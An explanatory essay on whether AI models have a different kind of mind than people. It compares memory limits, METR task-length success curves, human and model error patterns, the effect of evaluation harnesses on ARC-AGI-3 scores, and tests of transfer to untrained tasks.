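A mind with a missing part is not necessarily a different kind of mind. Some people with brain damage can no longer form lasting memories of events, yet they speak and reason much as they did before. Most of us would say they had lost an ability. The analogy is imperfect because people with amnesia can draw on years of earlier memories, whereas a model has never had an ordinary memory.

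Some limits on memory follow from a system's architecture. Suppose a system compresses everything it reads into 64 numbers of 16 bits each, or 1,024 bits. A random eight-digit code takes about 26.6 bits, so the system can store at most 38 such codes exactly, whatever it learned in training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, trained a small network with a 64-number memory, and it failed at exact recall 99.4% of the time. When they added one layer that could look back over the whole input, the errors disappeared. The added layer also gave the network far more memory, so the comparison was unequal, but no amount of training data would have made up for the smaller memory. Chen and colleagues argue that two networks can represent the world in similar ways and still differ in what they can do, because only one can access the detail it needs. Their experiments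 were small, and one of their predictions failed.

Developers often work around a weakness without removing it. They put many documents in the prompt to make up for the lack of long-term memory, or connect a model to a search engine because it misremembers facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Long prompts take a lot of computation and do not scale to work that takes weeks. People also use notebooks and libraries, so relying on outside help is not in itself a sign of a strange mind. It is one if the help replaces something people do for themselves all the time.

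Psychologists built the theory behind the scale by studying how people differ from one another, so it reveals little about abilities that nearly everyone has and nothing about abilities that only machines have. This limits what the scale can show about kinds of mind. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile because a total can hide a crucial failure. An uneven profile would not be unique to machines either, since a brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at remembering faces.

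### Half the time and four times in five

Models are also unreliable at tasks that seem to be within their ability. METR measures the length of task, in the time that a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. It fits each model's results with a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the length at which the chance is 50%, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original 2025 study, the length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of $h$, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86. A model that completes half of five-hour tasks would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 93% of 15-minute tasks.

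A system capable of five hours' work still fails one 15-minute task in fourteen. Any worker who occasionally makes a mistake that ruins the job would show some of this unevenness. A worker who had the same small chance of such a mistake every minute, and who completed half of all five-hour tasks, would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 97 minutes and 97% of 15-minute tasks. Models' success rates decline more slowly than this as tasks get longer, so they fail more of the short tasks than a constant chance of error would explain.

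One explanation is that some short tasks happen to fall in areas where a model is weak. The same could be true of people. A good accountant might fail a 15-minute plumbing job, so a test that mixed accountancy with plumbing would also flatten the accountant's curve. The gap between the 50% and 80% lengths would be evidence of a different kind of intelligence only if people with the same 50% length did much better on the short tasks.

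### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Errors offer a more direct comparison than correct answers, since networks that preferred texture to shape could get the right answer for the wrong reason. In everyday reasoning, people and models often fail on the same questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares their answers on problems with a missing word. Both did well on a sentence about where Ali was in relation to a wagon, but both tended to miss the word "colder" in a sentence about soup. Changing a single word or the framing of a problem could affect both in similar ways. People's overall accuracy was fairly low, but if they had been guessing at random, their errors would not have matched the models' errors on the same items.

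Models may have picked up these errors from text that people wrote, as the data argument predicts. The match is also incomplete. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that people and models made similar kinds of errors, but that order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models.

If a weak model is an unfinished version of a strong one, we might expect it to make the mistakes of a younger child. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tests this idea by comparing children with models that accept both pictures and text. For each question, the researchers measured how far the model's choices departed from the children's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

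$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose 70% of children answer a question correctly, 20% choose one tempting wrong answer, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that chooses each answer at the same rate as the children has a divergence from them of 0. A second model is also right 70% of the time, but chooses the tempting answer 5% of the time and one of the unpopular answers 20% of the time. It has the same score as the first model, but its divergence is about 0.21.

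In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made errors like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models were more like more able children. We would expect this if small models were incomplete in the way a child is. In vocabulary and visual pattern puzzles, however, how closely models matched children depended more on the particular model and usually varied little with the children's ability.

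Laboratory tasks from psychology show larger differences between models and people. In an *n-back* task, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one a fixed number of places earlier. People sometimes respond wrongly to a letter that appeared recently but in a different place. According to *CogBattery* (2026), models make this mistake too, but they also respond to many letters that did not appear recently. They made these false alarms at a rate about 26 percentage points higher than people did. A researcher who checked only whether recent letters caused more errors than other letters would conclude that models and people were alike.

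*CogBattery* also found that models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. The probabilities the models gave to their possible answers distinguished them about as well as people's confidence, so the models contained information that their stated confidence reflected poorly. Larger models were not consistently closer to people, which is hard to explain if better training simply completes a human-like mind.

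The most capable models also succeed where people fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgments. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people got right. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 46.8% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct and 17.8% of those for which all three were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single cause for its success. The model seemed better at coming up with possible answers and choosing among them. An expert human puzzler might show the same pattern, so this result alone does not point to a different method.

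Models can also be compared with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can make it hard to name a picture. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares patients with LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, on 175 pictures. When patients or LLaVA failed on the easiest pictures, they usually gave no answer. On seven of the ten pictures that patients found hardest, their most common error was to produce something that was not a word. LLaVA's errors on hard pictures were mostly missing answers or words with a related meaning. But patients have to assemble the sounds of a word and LLaVA does not, so some of this difference may come from how they produce answers rather than how they understand the pictures.

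The errors are most alike on familiar verbal problems and least alike on tasks such as the n-back, where the answer depends on how a system keeps track of what it has seen.

### A game with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this can matter. A model plays the benchmark's games through a *harness*, the software that displays each position, passes on the model's moves and determines what the model can see of its own past. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that are not public. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize reports the results at each reasoning setting in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

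| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also usually cheaper.

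OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why a harness can have such a large effect. After every move, the common harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

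The adapter contains no information about the games, such as which block opens a door, so it did not fill a gap in Astra's ability to work out the rules. Astra must have been able to do that itself, but the Standard harness prevented it from making full use of what it had worked out. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, but we would not conclude that they could not play chess.

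Something besides better memory also changed between the two models. Sol still scored only 38.3% when it kept its reasoning, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, while Astra scored above 96% at every setting. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra the hidden ones. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If an independent test confirmed this, it would suggest that other models also had much more of the ability than their standard scores showed. But such a result would need careful checking, because a more elaborate harness may do part of the task itself.

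The adapter results also count against the claim that models need far more experience than people do. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. Once a leading model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration even when they succeeded. The models had trained on vastly more text than any player had read, but the games were new to both.

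The best interpretation is that Astra can do what the games require, but that its ability is organised differently from a person's. People normally remember a plan from one move to the next automatically. A model's memory of its plan depends on software that developers can switch off, and without that software the best score fell by more than a third. The Standard harness therefore measures how well a model can choose what to write down for itself. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to win under those conditions. It would be useful to know how well people do when they have to rely on notes alone.

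### Tasks that nobody trained for

A higher score on a familiar test doesn't show whether a weakness was a gap, because the model may have become good only at that kind of test, like Sutskever's contest specialist. A better test is *transfer*, meaning whether training on some tasks improves performance on tasks the model wasn't trained on.

An experimenter could take two copies of a model, give only one extra practice on coding contests, and then test both on an unrelated task chosen in advance, such as planning a delivery route. If the practice raised the contest score by 20 points and the planning score by 15, it probably improved something general. If the planning score rose by only 1 point, developers would have to train for planning separately. Outsiders comparing finished models usually can't run this experiment because they don't have a copy without the extra practice.

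Epoch AI proposes a version that outsiders could try. They would find a test of something unusual that models had not seen in training, then check whether the scores followed the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models have seen. Tests also attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which makes failures look more typical than they are. One part of Artificial Analysis's index left out 30 of 70 physics questions because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. Dropping questions that models can already answer keeps the test useful for ranking them, but it also means the test will always show weaknesses.

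Hidden questions make it harder to train for a particular test. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rewording questions, since a model that had memorised an answer might fail on the new version. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its index to tests with private questions or answers. The best open model, one whose weights the public can download or soon will, fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. Open models may have depended more on familiar public tests. But the new tests also covered different and harder work, so either change could have widened the gap.

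New games provide some evidence of transfer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. It was a sequel, though, so the model could have read a great deal about the original. Astra's results on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are stronger evidence. It made up a compact notation to keep track of the objects, rules and plans in each game. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to handle combat and moving guards.

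These games were new, but they were all of one general type, with fixed rules and definite goals. Developers could have prepared a model by training it on many invented examples. A model that then coped with the hidden games would have learned a real skill that transferred to new cases, but this would not show how well it would do at work with no clear rules or way to win. ARC Prize says much the same about its own test, and does not claim that Astra is an AGI.
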